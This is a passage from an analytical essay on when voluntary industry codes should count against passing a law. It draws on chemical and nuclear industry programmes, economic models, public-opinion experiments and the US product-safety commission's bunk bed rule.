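The most likely reason is that firms could pass an audit without meeting any particular level of emissions. They only had to show that they had a management system and were making progress, according to a draft of the emissions paper (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013). Independent audits make it harder to fake compliance, but an auditor could still confirm that a plant had a pollution plan while the plant polluted about as much as before.

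Certification also had less to add by 2002, because government rules covered 75 percent of the programme's original activities, up from 13 percent in 1988, according to the same draft. The draft also reports signs that members' emissions fell faster than other plants' in 2009 and 2010, so certification may have needed time to work. But a deep recession had ended only in mid-2009, and it and the recovery may have affected members and non-members differently.

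King himself is more optimistic in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. He credits the industry with responding constructively to his criticism and cites a 2005 paper that linked membership to management systems that reduced toxic waste. That paper predates most of the certification, so the later studies are a better guide to certification's effect.

### The nuclear institute

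Nuclear power has a much stricter voluntary regime. After the March 1979 accident at Pennsylvania's Three Mile Island plant, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) notes that a panel appointed by President Carter had recommended it.

The institute inspects its members' plants with teams that include experienced staff from other companies. It rates each plant and shares the ratings with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run utility has to face colleagues who know its rating. A poor rating can also raise the utility's premiums with the industry's mutual insurer. The chief executives also govern the institute. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* describes a board of twelve chief executives and two presidents of member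 utilities.

Joseph Rees wrote the standard account, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). As King and Lenox summarise it, Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents but thought it had advantages that the chemical industry lacked. It had fewer firms to deal with, and government regulation limited competition between them, so a utility that spent heavily on safety had less reason to fear losing business to a careless rival.

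The institute also had the backing of the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Twice the institute chose to show the NRC its assessment of a member. The NRC then did its own inspections and, in one case, ordered a shutdown. Every other utility could see that ignoring the institute might bring in a regulator that could close its plant. The chemical association had nothing comparable, since its heaviest penalty was expulsion and firms were already free to leave.

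It is hard to tell how much the institute itself has improved safety. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries almost every firm tends to join a programme at about the same time, which is good for the public but leaves researchers with no comparison group. Comparing nuclear safety before and after 1979 would not isolate the institute's effect either, because other things also changed after Three Mile Island, including the regulator's behaviour.

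The nuclear industry gives INPO only part of the credit for its improvement. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade group, attributes two decades of improvement to INPO, utilities' safety culture, a strong independent regulator and the regulator's focus on the largest risks. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, speaking for INPO, gives most of the credit to the utilities' own teams.

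So the nuclear record supports combining a private inspectorate with a public regulator. It is weak evidence of how the inspectorate would do alone, because the inspectorate has always worked alongside the regulator. The two bodies remain close and jointly prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), the latest US submission under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. When the US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered a similar institute for offshore drilling, its co-chairman Bill Reilly said any such body would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal.

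The institute's future coverage will depend on whether new companies join. In July 2026 TerraPower became the first developer of advanced reactors to do so, according to American Nuclear Society's *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). A developer that stays out avoids the peer inspections, but it still needs a federal licence to operate a reactor in the United States, so some safety rules apply to it anyway.

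### Orders for synthetic DNA

Without a regulator of that kind, holdouts can do much more damage. Some companies that make DNA to order voluntarily check orders to avoid supplying material that could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. An outbreak could harm anyone, so the people these checks protect have even less leverage than a factory's neighbours.

Broad participation may also reduce harm less for DNA orders than for pollution. If firms that produce 90 percent of an industry's pollution cut it by half and the others change nothing, total pollution falls by 45 percent. If suppliers with 90 percent of the DNA market check their orders, the risk may fall by much less than 90 percent, because the rare customer who intends harm has a reason to look for a supplier that doesn't check.

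Holdouts also give participants a commercial reason to want a rule that binds everyone. A supplier that checks orders has to pay for the work and may lose impatient customers to rivals that skip it. Even if participants do their checks perfectly, a law could remove the risk from suppliers outside the scheme, at little extra cost to those that already check.

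## How much of a code's success is owed to the threat of law?

Firms that restrain themselves to protect outsiders often do so because they expect a law if they don't. This threat of regulation complicates the argument from success. In the opening example, harm was 20 units under the code, which made a law worth −5. But if firms keep to the code only because a law remains possible, harm stays at 20 only while that possibility remains. Ruling the law out could send harm back towards 100, and against that baseline the same law is worth 75.

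If customers will pay more for a cleaner product, firms might continue to restrain themselves without any threat of law. However, Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, finds consumer demand an unconvincing explanation when the improvement is to a production process or an intermediate good. Few car buyers, for example, consider how the steelmaker handled its waste.

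### Forestalling a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model how firms forestall a law. They treat politics as a market that consumers must spend money and effort to enter, since people who want a law have to find each other, raise funds and lobby.

The model has three stages. Firms first choose how much to cut pollution voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to pay the cost of organising for a law, which would force the firms to cut more. Finally, the firms compete for customers, with production costs that depend on how much they have cut pollution. In this model, firms keep consumers out of politics by making them better off, so that they have less to gain from a law. In most economic models of entry, by contrast, an incumbent keeps a rival out by making entry unprofitable, for instance by building so much capacity that a newcomer would face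 a price war.

A simplified illustration with invented numbers shows how much restraint this takes. Suppose each unit of restraint is worth 10 to consumers, a law would deliver 8 units, and organising for it would cost 30. Consumers who organise end up with 80 − 30 = 50. Five voluntary units are also worth 50, so if the firms offer five, consumers have no reason to organise. More generally, if organising costs K, forestalling the law takes v units, where

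10v = 80 − K.

If organising costs consumers 10, the firms need to offer seven units. If it costs 70, one is enough, and at 80 or more the firms can offer nothing, because consumers would never organise. Voluntary restraint is thus weakest where the people harmed find it hardest to act together, even if the harm is just as great. People across a continent who each bear a small share of a risk, for example, find it harder to organise than a factory's neighbours, who can meet in a school hall.

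The strength of the likely law also matters. If lobbying would weaken the law from 8 units to 5, and organising costs 30, the firms could forestall it with only 2 units of self-regulation.

Suppose a legislature sees the five units, calls the code a success and promises never to pass a law. The promise has the same effect as raising K above 80. If the firms had expected the promise, they would have offered nothing. Success at five units therefore doesn't show that the legislature can safely withdraw the threat.

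So far the illustration treats the industry as one decision-maker, but Maxwell and colleagues find that firms free-ride when they cannot coordinate. Suppose there are ten identical firms and each unit of restraint costs 6. The law would cost them 48 in total, or 4.8 each, while forestalling it costs 30. A firm that expects no others to act won't act either, because it would have to spend 30 to avoid a cost of 4.8.

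But the code can survive free-riding. Seven of the ten firms could supply all the restraint needed at a cost of about 4.3 each. If one of them left, restraint would fall below five units, the law would follow and the leaver would pay 4.8, so each is slightly better off staying. The other three pay nothing. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, reach a similar result in a model of an industry facing a possible emissions tax, where some firms still have a reason to take part despite the free riders. In practice, firms won't know exactly how much restraint is enough, and any of the seven might leave in the hope that the code would survive without it.

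### When both sides gain

Maxwell and colleagues conclude that both firms and consumers are better off when firms forestall a law in this way. Firms would have waited for the law if that were cheaper, and consumers would have organised if they expected to do better that way. In the illustration, the firms pay 30 instead of 48, while consumers get 50 either way. In the full model consumers gain as well, because voluntary cuts improve what they would get by organising, so the firms have to offer more to keep them from doing it.

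The gain comes from avoiding a political fight. In the illustration, the law would have given consumers three more units, worth 30, but they would have spent 30 to get it. If they have already organised and a bill is ready for a vote, they cannot recover that money, and they should compare the law's 80 with the code's 50. The extra three units would cost the firms 18, so passing the law is now worthwhile unless it costs more than 12 to run. This matters because legislatures often hear about a successful code only after campaigners have paid to put a bill in front of them.

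The result also assumes that the consumers in the model include everyone who is harmed and know what the firms have done. Most importantly, it assumes that voluntary restraint is binding, so that firms cannot undo their cuts once consumers have decided not to organise. This is reasonable for equipment that is expensive to install and cheap to run, but much less so for a promise about future conduct, which a firm can rewrite, as some AI developers have done with their safety pledges.

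If the cuts are permanent, a legislature can withdraw the threat of law without losing them, although it shouldn't expect further cuts when new risks appear. If firms can reverse the cuts, consumers may have given up their chance of a law for a temporary benefit. The possibility that consumers will organise later may deter firms from reversing the cuts, but only if organising remains about as easy as before. Campaigners who disband after a voluntary deal may find it hard to start again. They may also find less support, since in the experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation* even modest programmes dissuaded people from seeking stricter rules.

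### Toxic releases

Maxwell and colleagues tested their theory on releases of 17 toxic chemicals across US states from 1988 to 1992. They could not observe how likely firms thought a law was, so they used membership of conservation groups as a proxy, because it should be easier to organise for a law where many people already belong to such a group. They found that firms cut releases more where membership was higher, as the theory predicts, but their measures of a state's political climate had no significant effect.

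The null result is surprising if the threat of law drives firms' behaviour, since firms should worry more about a law in states whose politicians favour environmental regulation. Perhaps firms were mainly worried about federal law, which a single state's politics would barely affect. The test could also have missed a moderate effect, since there were at most fifty states to compare. The membership result is good evidence that organised citizens affect what firms do. It is weaker evidence that they do so through the threat of a law, because conservation groups can also put pressure on firms through tactics such as publicising their releases or organising boycotts.

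Maxwell and colleagues also cite the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme, a voluntary scheme to halve releases of certain chemicals by 1995. From 1991 to 1994, releases of these chemicals fell by 42 percent, while releases of other reported chemicals fell by 22 percent.

That gap doesn't measure the effect of a threat, or even of the programme, because it compares chemicals rather than firms, and the agency chose which chemicals to include. A treaty already restricted two of those chemicals, so part of the fall probably came from existing law. The evaluations mentioned earlier also disagree about whether taking part reduced emissions at all.

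It is also unclear what firms hoped to avoid by joining. According to Innes and Sam (2008), the agency described participation as "enforcement neutral", meaning firms would get no extra scrutiny for staying out and no relief for joining. Firms may have doubted this. Innes and Sam cite theoretical work by Maxwell and Decker in which a firm that invests in making pollution cheaper to control can face a lower chance of enforcement, which encourages the investment. The agency's later Performance Track programme openly offered members rewards, including less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits. A firm that joins for these reasons wants relief from existing laws and might drop out if those laws disappeared.

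A government may even set up a voluntary programme because it has no credible threat. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) considers schemes in which government offers firms a little technical help and good publicity for reaching environmental goals. Earlier papers had treated these schemes as a cheap way to avoid inefficient regulation. In Lyon's more general model, they may instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out an environmental tax. Mazurek's *Government-Sponsored Voluntary Programs for Firms* counts 42 voluntary initiatives that the agency and industry associations had developed at the US federal level since 1988. If Lyon is right, that number may partly reflect how hard it was to pass stronger measures.

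### When restraint invites a law

Restraint can also make a law more likely. In Denicolò's model, a government would like to require a clean technology but worries that it costs too much. The firms know the cost, but a firm that would profit from the requirement has reason to claim the cost is low whatever the truth, so the government ignores such claims. If the firm instead adopts the technology early, when doing so would lose money unless the cost were low, the government has some reason to believe that the cost is low.

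A firm may want to bring about a law that raises its own costs if the law raises its rival's costs more. In Denicolò's two-firm example, the clean technology always costs the leader less than the follower, and it costs the leader either nothing or a substantial amount. The table converts the results of his formulas to a scale on which each firm's profit is 100 when both use the dirty technology.

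| | Clean technology costs the leader nothing | Clean technology costs the leader a substantial amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's profit if it goes clean alone | 100 | 56 |
| Leader's profit if a law makes both firms go clean | 156 | 127 |
| Follower's profit if a law makes both firms go clean | 25 | 14 |

If the clean technology costs the leader nothing, the leader loses nothing by adopting it early and gains a great deal from the law. If the cost is high, the leader gives up 44 in the period before the law to gain 27 in the period after it. Early adoption is then worthwhile only if the second period counts for at least 1.65 times as much as the first, for instance because the law will last much longer than the wait for it. Otherwise, only a low-cost leader goes clean early, so a government that sees a leader do this can safely infer that the cost is low and pass the law.

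If it does pay, a high-cost leader has a reason to bluff, and the government has to allow for that. Suppose it puts the chance of low costs at 30 percent and will legislate only if it thinks the chance is at least 60 percent. Suppose also that high-cost leaders bluff two times in seven. When the government sees a leader go clean, it should put the chance of low costs at

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 2/7) = 0.6,

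which is just enough to make legislating an option. In this kind of equilibrium, the government sometimes passes the law and sometimes doesn't, and on some occasions it passes a law that costs more than it is worth. So even when firms go beyond the law of their own accord, and at real expense, this doesn't prove that a stricter law is a good idea.

Denicolò says his model holds only under restrictive conditions. The leader must profit from the law even though its own costs rise, and must care enough about later profits. The law must be worth having only if compliance is cheap, and the government must be unsure enough about the cost that it wouldn't legislate without a signal. He offers the model as a complement to the forestalling account and gives two cases that seem to fit his model better.

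In the 1980s the oil company Arco developed a cleaner gasoline, and it later asked California's air regulator to base the state's fuel standards on that gasoline. Arco supported the regulator's 1992 rules, which the industry association strongly opposed. A study by Brown found that the industry became more concentrated afterwards, which suggests that Arco may have gained at its rivals' expense. Similarly, the chemical company DuPont left an alliance of producers of chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, and by the mid-1980s was lobbying for tighter rules on these chemicals. DuPont held patents on substitutes and gained substantial market power when the rules came in.

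A legislature cannot tell from the order of events which account applies. If a law follows voluntary restraint, the restraint may have been a signal, but it may also have been an attempt to forestall the law that failed or only weakened it. Or firms may have been preparing for a law they expected anyway. Denicolò cites research on the US appliance-efficiency law of 1987 and the clean-air amendments of 1990. The research found that firms had gone beyond the old rules before the new ones arrived, but could not establish why. What firms lobby for is more informative, because firms trying to forestall a law would most like it never to pass, whereas a firm that is signalling may campaign for it.

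Signalling gives some support to the argument that a code's success shows a law to be affordable. But a leader's voluntary action is evidence about its own costs. In Denicolò's example, the government knows how much more the follower would have to pay, which a real legislature usually doesn't. DuPont's willingness to accept limits on chlorofluorocarbons was poor evidence of what the limits would cost a rival without its patents. The argument is stronger when ordinary firms, with no special technology, have kept to the code for some time.

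A code may be weak because firms are reluctant to reveal how much they can do, so legislators shouldn't treat it as the most that firms can bear. According to *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, a firm with low costs that doesn't want a law has reason to limit what it does voluntarily. If it takes only small steps along with everyone else, it somewhat reduces the risk of regulation and keeps its chance of lenient treatment if regulation comes. Larger steps would reduce the risk further but might reveal that it could afford strict rules.

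### Bargaining and delay

In Maxwell and colleagues' model, firms choose their own level of restraint, and they choose the lowest that will work. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) instead models a regulator bargaining with a polluter under the threat of a possible law, and the result depends on who has more bargaining power and how serious that threat is. Agreements can also reduce compliance costs by leaving firms more freedom over methods (Segerson and Miceli, 1997, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*).

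Suppose, in the earlier example, that the law requiring 8 units has an even chance of passing and would cost the firms 6 a unit. Their expected cost is then 24. If they can make voluntary cuts for 4 a unit, they will agree to anything up to 6 units. The regulator can expect 4 units on average if it waits for the legislature, so any agreement between 4 and 6 units suits both sides. The stronger the regulator's bargaining position, the closer the agreement will be to 6. A weak regulator might even accept fewer than 4 to avoid the expense of administering the law.

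If the law is certain to pass, the firms will agree to as many as twelve units and the regulator will insist on at least eight. The same industry, with the same costs, could therefore sign a code much weaker than the law or a stricter one.

In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) model how regulation, self-regulation and consumer boycotts interact over time. They find that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay. A regulator that hopes firms will solve the problem themselves has a reason to put off an expensive rule, and the harm continues in the meantime.

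Comparing a law with a finished code leaves out what society loses while waiting for the code. In the opening example, the code looks better than the law by 5 a year. But if waiting means one extra year at 100, society loses 75 compared with passing the law at once, and the code takes fifteen years to make up the difference.

Egorov and Harstad also find that who benefits depends on whether there is an active regulator. Without one, firms restrain themselves to prevent or end boycotts, and this private pressure helps activists and harms firms. With an active regulator, firms restrain themselves to prevent public regulation, which benefits firms and harms activists. This seems to conflict with the finding that both sides gain when firms forestall a law. The difference may be that consumers in Maxwell and colleagues' model have to pay for a campaign to get any law. If a regulator was ready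 to act anyway, voluntary restraint saves the public no such expense and may only delay the rule or replace it with something weaker.

### Inspections

Firms also behave differently when officials are likely to inspect them under an existing law. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied US industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act. Some had committed to policing their own compliance, and Short and Toffel examined which of them followed through.

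Plants that committed to regulating themselves were more likely to follow through if they and their competitors were under heavy regulatory surveillance. They were also more likely to follow through if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Surveillance and threats may work differently. A plant that promises to police itself because an official has threatened it may only want to end the threat. A plant that volunteers may actually intend to improve, and regular inspections give its managers a reason to keep improving and some assurance that competitors aren't cutting corners. Plants that volunteer may also be better run to begin with, which would explain part of the difference.

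These findings fit the nuclear industry, where a regulator with its own inspectors backed up the industry's institute. They also suggest that announcing a law and waiting for a code may not be enough, since firms can adopt the code to satisfy the legislature and then neglect it.

Short and Toffel found that plants with a poor compliance history were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. They conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional, deterrence-based enforcement. An industry's average record can hide this problem, because good results at well-run plants may make a code look successful while the plants most likely to cause harm have changed very little. If a legislature relaxed inspections because of that average, it would ease the pressure on those plants too.

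## Does a voluntary regime reduce public demand for a law?

The theory of forestalling assumes that people want a law less once firms have restrained themselves. Researchers have tested this with survey experiments, in which they describe a voluntary programme to a randomly chosen group of participants and then ask all participants how much they support a law. Because the group is chosen at random, a large enough difference in support must come from the description. The results differ even in the direction of the effect, though differences in what participants heard explain some of this variation.

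### When a whole industry acts

The main evidence that voluntary action reduces demand for a law comes from *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation*, by the political scientist Michael Tomz and his Stanford colleagues Neil Malhotra and Benoît Monin. They ran experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that press for environmental rules. Audubon, an American bird-conservation group, helped them reach the activists. According to Dana and Nadler's *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019), the experiments covered six environmental issues and included a proposed ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink.

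All three groups became less keen on strict government rules after learning of fairly modest voluntary programmes. In the published version, the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. The 2017 working-paper version of *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation* reported an effect only when nearly all companies had joined. The published wording is safer to rely on, and it implies that a code with many holdouts could still reduce demand for a law somewhat, which the earlier wording rules out.

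The results for activists and officials may matter more than those for voters. In the forestalling model, a law can pass only if somebody pays to organise a campaign, and in practice that is usually an activist group. A code that didn't change voters' views could still prevent a law if it led activists to spend their money on something else.

### When one company acts

Dana and Nadler started from two opposing predictions. After a company acts, people might want a law less because they think the private sector is handling the problem, or more because the company's action draws their attention to something that needs regulating. The American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility*, which describes a research project on the same question, gives the example of McDonald's giving up eggs from caged hens. Its customers might conclude that a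 ban on cages is unnecessary, or that cages must be bad if even McDonald's objects to them.

In two studies, Dana and Nadler found that announced changes to corporate practice can increase support for legislation, though the effect depends on a person's politics. Kim, Macey and Underhill (2023), in *Does ESG Crowd Out Support For Government Regulation?*, describe the increase as moderate and say it appeared particularly among conservatives. (ESG, short for environmental, social and governance, is the usual label for such corporate programmes.) Someone who distrusts regulators may be more willing to accept a rule if a large business already follows it. Dana and Nadler suggest that legislators could use corporate endorsements when they explain a bill to the public.

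These findings are compatible with a fall in support for a law when a whole industry acts. If one restaurant chain stops buying eggs from caged hens, most hens are still in cages and a law would affect nearly as many as before, but if every buyer stops, few caged hens are left for a law to affect.

The laws differed too. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require the practice the company had adopted, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws much stricter than the voluntary programmes. A company that already uses cage-free eggs has shown that a cage-free law is practical, but a retailer that has trimmed its packaging hasn't shown that shops could manage without any plastic. After reading about a voluntary programme, the same person could therefore reasonably become more willing to support a law requiring the same practice and less willing to support a stricter one.

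### A replication that found almost nothing

Kim and colleagues tried to settle the question with two experiments on more than 2,800 people, using samples designed to represent the US population. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select a favorable result afterwards.

The first experiment used Coca-Cola's real pledges on plastic waste. Some participants read about the pledges and others didn't. Separately, some learned that the company supported a bill requiring refundable deposits on bottles, some that it opposed one, and some learned nothing about its position. Coca-Cola had supported such bills in some places and opposed them in others, so the researchers didn't have to deceive anyone. The pledges had no statistically significant effect on support for the bill. They improved participants' view of the company's morality and credibility, but they didn't make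 its position on the bill more persuasive.

In their second experiment, Kim and colleagues tried to make opinions as easy to change as possible. They chose neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides that harm bees, because few people have firm views on them and because Malhotra and colleagues had found their largest effect on this topic. Participants read about Walmart's efforts to reduce the use of these chemicals, with an endorsement from the campaign group Friends of the Earth. Everyone also read arguments against regulation, to give people who wanted to oppose it a respectable reason. The researchers then asked about a full ban, a ban for lawns and gardens, and a labelling rule.

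Support for regulation was about 3 points out of 100 higher among people who had read about Walmart than among people who hadn't, and about 5 points higher when Kim and colleagues compared each person's own answers. They consider this too small to matter. Their further analysis suggests two larger reactions partly cancelled out. People who read about Walmart thought the company less likely to oppose regulation, and those who believed this tended to support regulation more. But people who read about Walmart also thought somebody was already fixing the problem, and those who believed that tended to support regulation less. This part of the evidence is weaker because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random but not the beliefs.

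The Walmart result concerns a single company, so it doesn't contradict the finding about whole industries. Kim and colleagues therefore also repeated the whole-industry test and found no effect in the full sample. Among participants who passed a check that they had understood the information as intended, support fell by less than two points, a drop that was only marginally significant.

This result is strong evidence against the claim that an industry can reduce public demand for a law by adopting a modest code, but it doesn't disprove it. By 2023 many people may have assumed that large companies had environmental programmes, in which case reading about another one would tell them little. Any effect on their opinions would already have happened, in the comparison group as well. The experiment also covered only the general public. Kim and colleagues say their work provides little evidence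 on whether voluntary efforts help firms that lobby regulators directly, or whether they lead activists to campaign against companies instead of for laws.

### What Swiss voters respond to

Switzerland is a good place to study these questions because its citizens vote directly on policies. *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2021) describes an experiment with 1,564 people, set around a national referendum on how Swiss firms behave abroad. About 60 percent of participants initially supported state intervention. Self-regulation lowered that support, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially.

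Swiss voters were almost evenly split on a proposal for compulsory checks on corporate supply chains. It won a majority of the national vote but failed because it didn't also win a majority of the cantons, as Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2021) note in *Citizen preferences on private-public co-regulation in environmental governance*. An effect of a few points, which can look trivial in a survey, can decide a vote that close.

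That second study, of 1,941 Swiss citizens, examined what makes a partly voluntary scheme acceptable. Each participant made five choices, each between two schemes. All the schemes aimed at a target set by the government, either for the financial sector's climate-damaging investments or for farmers' use of pesticides. The schemes differed in who chose the measures, whether firms' reports were public, who checked the reports, and whether binding rules would follow if firms missed the target. If a feature made no difference, participants would choose schemes containing it half the time.

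| Feature of the scheme | How often participants chose schemes with it |
|---|---|
| Firms alone choose the measures | 32% |
| Parliament alone chooses the measures | 43% |
| Firms, campaign groups and parliament choose together | 65% |
| Nobody checks firms' reports | 37% |
| Government officials check the reports | 52% |
| Officials and campaign groups both check | 60% |

Making firms' reports public added 13 percentage points. Compared with no commitment to binding rules, a commitment to impose them in 2025 if firms fell short added 18 points, while one for 2045 added only 5. People who cared more about the environment wanted the binding rules sooner. Participants' ratings of how effective the schemes were likely to be followed much the same pattern as their choices.

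So people care about more than the number of firms that sign, at least when someone sets out the details. They want outsiders to check the results and a law to follow if the results are poor. But they were choosing between schemes, and preferring a well-monitored one doesn't show how far it would reduce demand for a law. Outside an experiment, people may hear only that an industry has made a promise.

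The study found that when parliament adopted a policy designed by business and campaign groups, the share of people who held parliament responsible for the outcome fell by about 5 percentage points, whether the policy had succeeded or failed. This gives politicians an incentive to leave the design to others, because they may escape a little of the blame if the policy fails.

Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, examined what happens when someone challenges an industry's claims. He surveyed 2,112 Swiss citizens about either plastic packaging or emissions from imported cars. One group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure, another read about firms' voluntary measures, and a third read the same account of those measures followed by an accusation of greenwashing (exaggerating or faking environmental progress). In the packaging version, retailers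 promised a cut of at least 12,000 tonnes, almost 5 percent of Swiss households' plastic waste.

The accusation made people think self-regulation was less effective and doubt more that profit and environmental protection go together, but it barely raised their support for a law. People on the political right were more likely to change their minds, perhaps because the accusation told them something they didn't already believe. Kolcava suggests that many others had settled views on plastic waste after years of public debate. Legislators therefore shouldn't expect public pressure to lead quickly to a fix when critics expose a weak code.

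None of these experiments was about AI. Applying their results to frontier AI requires guessing how settled people's views on AI regulation are, since settled views changed least, and whether people would see a safety pledge as the act of one company or of an industry.

### Is the response justified?

A fall in support for a law isn't a mistake in itself. Kolcava sets out how a thoughtful citizen might reason, in a formula from his earlier work with colleagues:

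R = R(P(L), M(L)).

Here R is demand for further government policy, and L is how much people think firms are already doing. P is how effective they expect further policy to be, and M is how much they think the next improvement would cost. As L rises, people see less of the problem left for a law to solve, so P falls. They also think firms have already made the cheap improvements, so M rises. Both changes reduce R. This resembles the argument in the opening example, except that L is what people believe about the code, which may be very different from what the code achieves.

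People would misjudge L if they went mainly by how many firms had joined. In the opening example, harm was 100 units without any rules, and a law was worth passing if more than 25 units would otherwise remain. If every firm signs a code that cuts its harm by a tenth, 90 units remain and the law is worth 65. If firms responsible for only half the harm sign a code that cuts theirs by four-fifths, 60 units remain and the law is worth 35. The second code weakens the case for a law far more, even though the first sounds more impressive when announced.

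There is a good reply on the public's behalf. One of a law's main advantages over a code is that it binds holdouts, and if there are no holdouts that advantage disappears. Let s be the fraction by which the code cuts its members' harm and c its coverage, measured as a share of the original harm. The harm that remains is 100 × (1 − sc), so the law stops being worth passing when

sc ≥ 0.75.

If the code cuts members' harm by four-fifths, coverage has to reach about 94 percent before the law is no longer worth having. The law is still worth 11 at 80 percent coverage, and −5 at full coverage. Someone who keeps supporting a law until nearly every firm has joined, and then stops, could therefore be reasoning well. The case for waiting that long to drop support is even stronger where a single holdout can do great damage, as with a DNA supplier that doesn't check its orders. Ordinary people can also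 learn how many firms have joined more easily than how strict the code is.

But the same condition limits the reply. Because c cannot exceed 1, a code that cuts harm by less than three-quarters can't make this law redundant, even with full participation. The programmes that Malhotra and colleagues described were modest, so full participation justified at most a modest fall in support. A very small fall isn't always sensible either, because if a code had removed nearly all the harm, people who wanted the law just as much as before would be ignoring the improvement.

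Firms can also exploit people who judge a code by how many firms join it. It is easier to get every firm to sign a code that requires little, and Kolcava expects broad but shallow commitments to be the usual result when an industry wants to reduce political pressure with as little effort as possible. If support for a bill drops after such a code appears, a legislature shouldn't treat the drop as further evidence that the code works, because the public may simply be reacting to the same list of signatories that the industry has already shown the legislature.

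## When does existing law treat a working voluntary standard as a reason not to regulate?

Since 1981, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has had to rely on an industry's own safety standard, instead of writing a rule, if the standard works well enough. The commission covers about 10,000 types of product, from cribs to lawn mowers. A legislature can decide how much weight to give successful self-regulation, but the commission has to apply a legal test. American free-speech law and European rules on product design include similar tests, although the tests differ on how much success is enough and who has to prove it.

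### The product-safety test

*Title 15* of the U.S. Code requires the Consumer Product Safety Commission to rely on a voluntary standard whenever compliance with it "would eliminate or adequately reduce the risk of injury" and substantial compliance is likely. These conditions correspond to adequacy and coverage, two of the four tests of success set out at the start.

The commission first applies the test soon after a rulemaking begins. It may open the rulemaking with a notice inviting firms to declare plans to write or revise a voluntary standard. If it decides that the resulting standard is likely to reduce the risk adequately and that firms are likely to comply, it must end the rulemaking and announce that it is relying on the standard.

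Congress tightened this procedure in 1990. The commission can now end a rulemaking only if the standard already exists, meaning the body developing it has given final approval, even if the standard has not yet taken effect. The commission must first let manufacturers, consumers and others comment in writing. It must also devise procedures to monitor compliance with any standard it relies on. It can deny a petition for a rule because of a voluntary standard only if the standard exists and meets both conditions.

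Where firms have adopted and implemented a voluntary standard, the commission can issue a rule only if it finds that the standard is unlikely to reduce the risk adequately or that substantial compliance is unlikely. The U.S. Code also requires it to find that the rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs and that no less burdensome requirement would adequately reduce the risk.

The commission has written few rules under this procedure. According to *The Consumer Product Safety Act*, a 2018 legal analysis by the Congressional Research Service, the commission had issued about 40 mandatory rules and bans under the Act since 1972, most of them before the 1981 amendments. Those amendments also made rulemaking slower and more expensive, so the duty to rely on voluntary standards may explain only part of the decline.

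Congress did not define "substantial compliance", and in 1999 the commission had to decide whether 90 percent was enough.

### Bunk beds

A small child can die in a bunk bed by slipping feet first through a gap too narrow for the head. A voluntary standard from the standards body ASTM called for guardrails on both sides of the upper bunk and limited the size of openings. The Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Safety Standard for Bunk Beds* (1999) records 57 reported deaths from entrapment between January 1990 and August 1999. All but two of the victims were three or younger. The reports were incomplete, and the commission estimated that about ten children a year were dying this way.

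Nobody had good data on compliance. The commission's engineers estimated that about half of the beds made between 1979 and 1986 met the standard's requirements for the upper bunk, rising to three-quarters by 1992 and up to 90 percent or more after that. Forty firms, all of which complied, made 75 to 80 percent of the beds. The staff knew of another 127 firms and believed that these now complied too, after a series of recalls. But they had believed this after every round of checks since 1994, and each time they later found more manufacturers. The recalls had covered more than 630,000 beds and bed kits, more than the industry sold in a year.

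The commission issued a rule and made both possible findings. It found the standard inadequate partly because it allowed a gap of up to 15 inches at each end of the wall-side guardrail. Two children had died by slipping through such gaps in beds that met the standard. The staff judged that the voluntary standard could have prevented 39 of the 57 deaths and that the new rule could have prevented 42.

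The commission also found that 90 percent was not substantial compliance for this product. It declined to set one percentage for all products because it thought the acceptable rate depends on the hazard. In this case, infants and young children had died while using the beds in the ordinary way. Beds also stay in use for many years and pass from family to family. Almost anyone can start making them, so some small firms would always ignore the standard. A 10 percent failure rate meant perhaps 50,000 unsafe beds a year. The commission said it might be more lenient with products that rarely kill, wear out quickly or come from a few stable manufacturers.

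Ten years earlier, the commission had accepted a similar figure when it turned down a petition for a rule. The industry was then predicting 90 percent compliance by April 1989. By 1999 compliance was no higher than that forecast, and the commission noted that deaths had not fallen. But the death count is weaker evidence than it seems, because a bunk bed lasts about 15 years, so many children in the 1990s were sleeping in beds from the 1980s. Deaths could have stayed high for years even if every new bed had been safe.

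### What the last 10 percent was worth

The commission's own figures give a rough idea of how much a rule could still achieve. It estimated that between 1.2 and 2.4 million beds in use did not meet the voluntary standard, and that the rule addressed about seven deaths a year on beds of this kind. If there were 1.2 million, the risk was 5.8 deaths a year per million beds. At $5 million per death, that comes to about $29 per bed per year. Over a bed's 15-year life, with future years discounted at 3 percent, the total is

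$29 × 11.9 ≈ $350.

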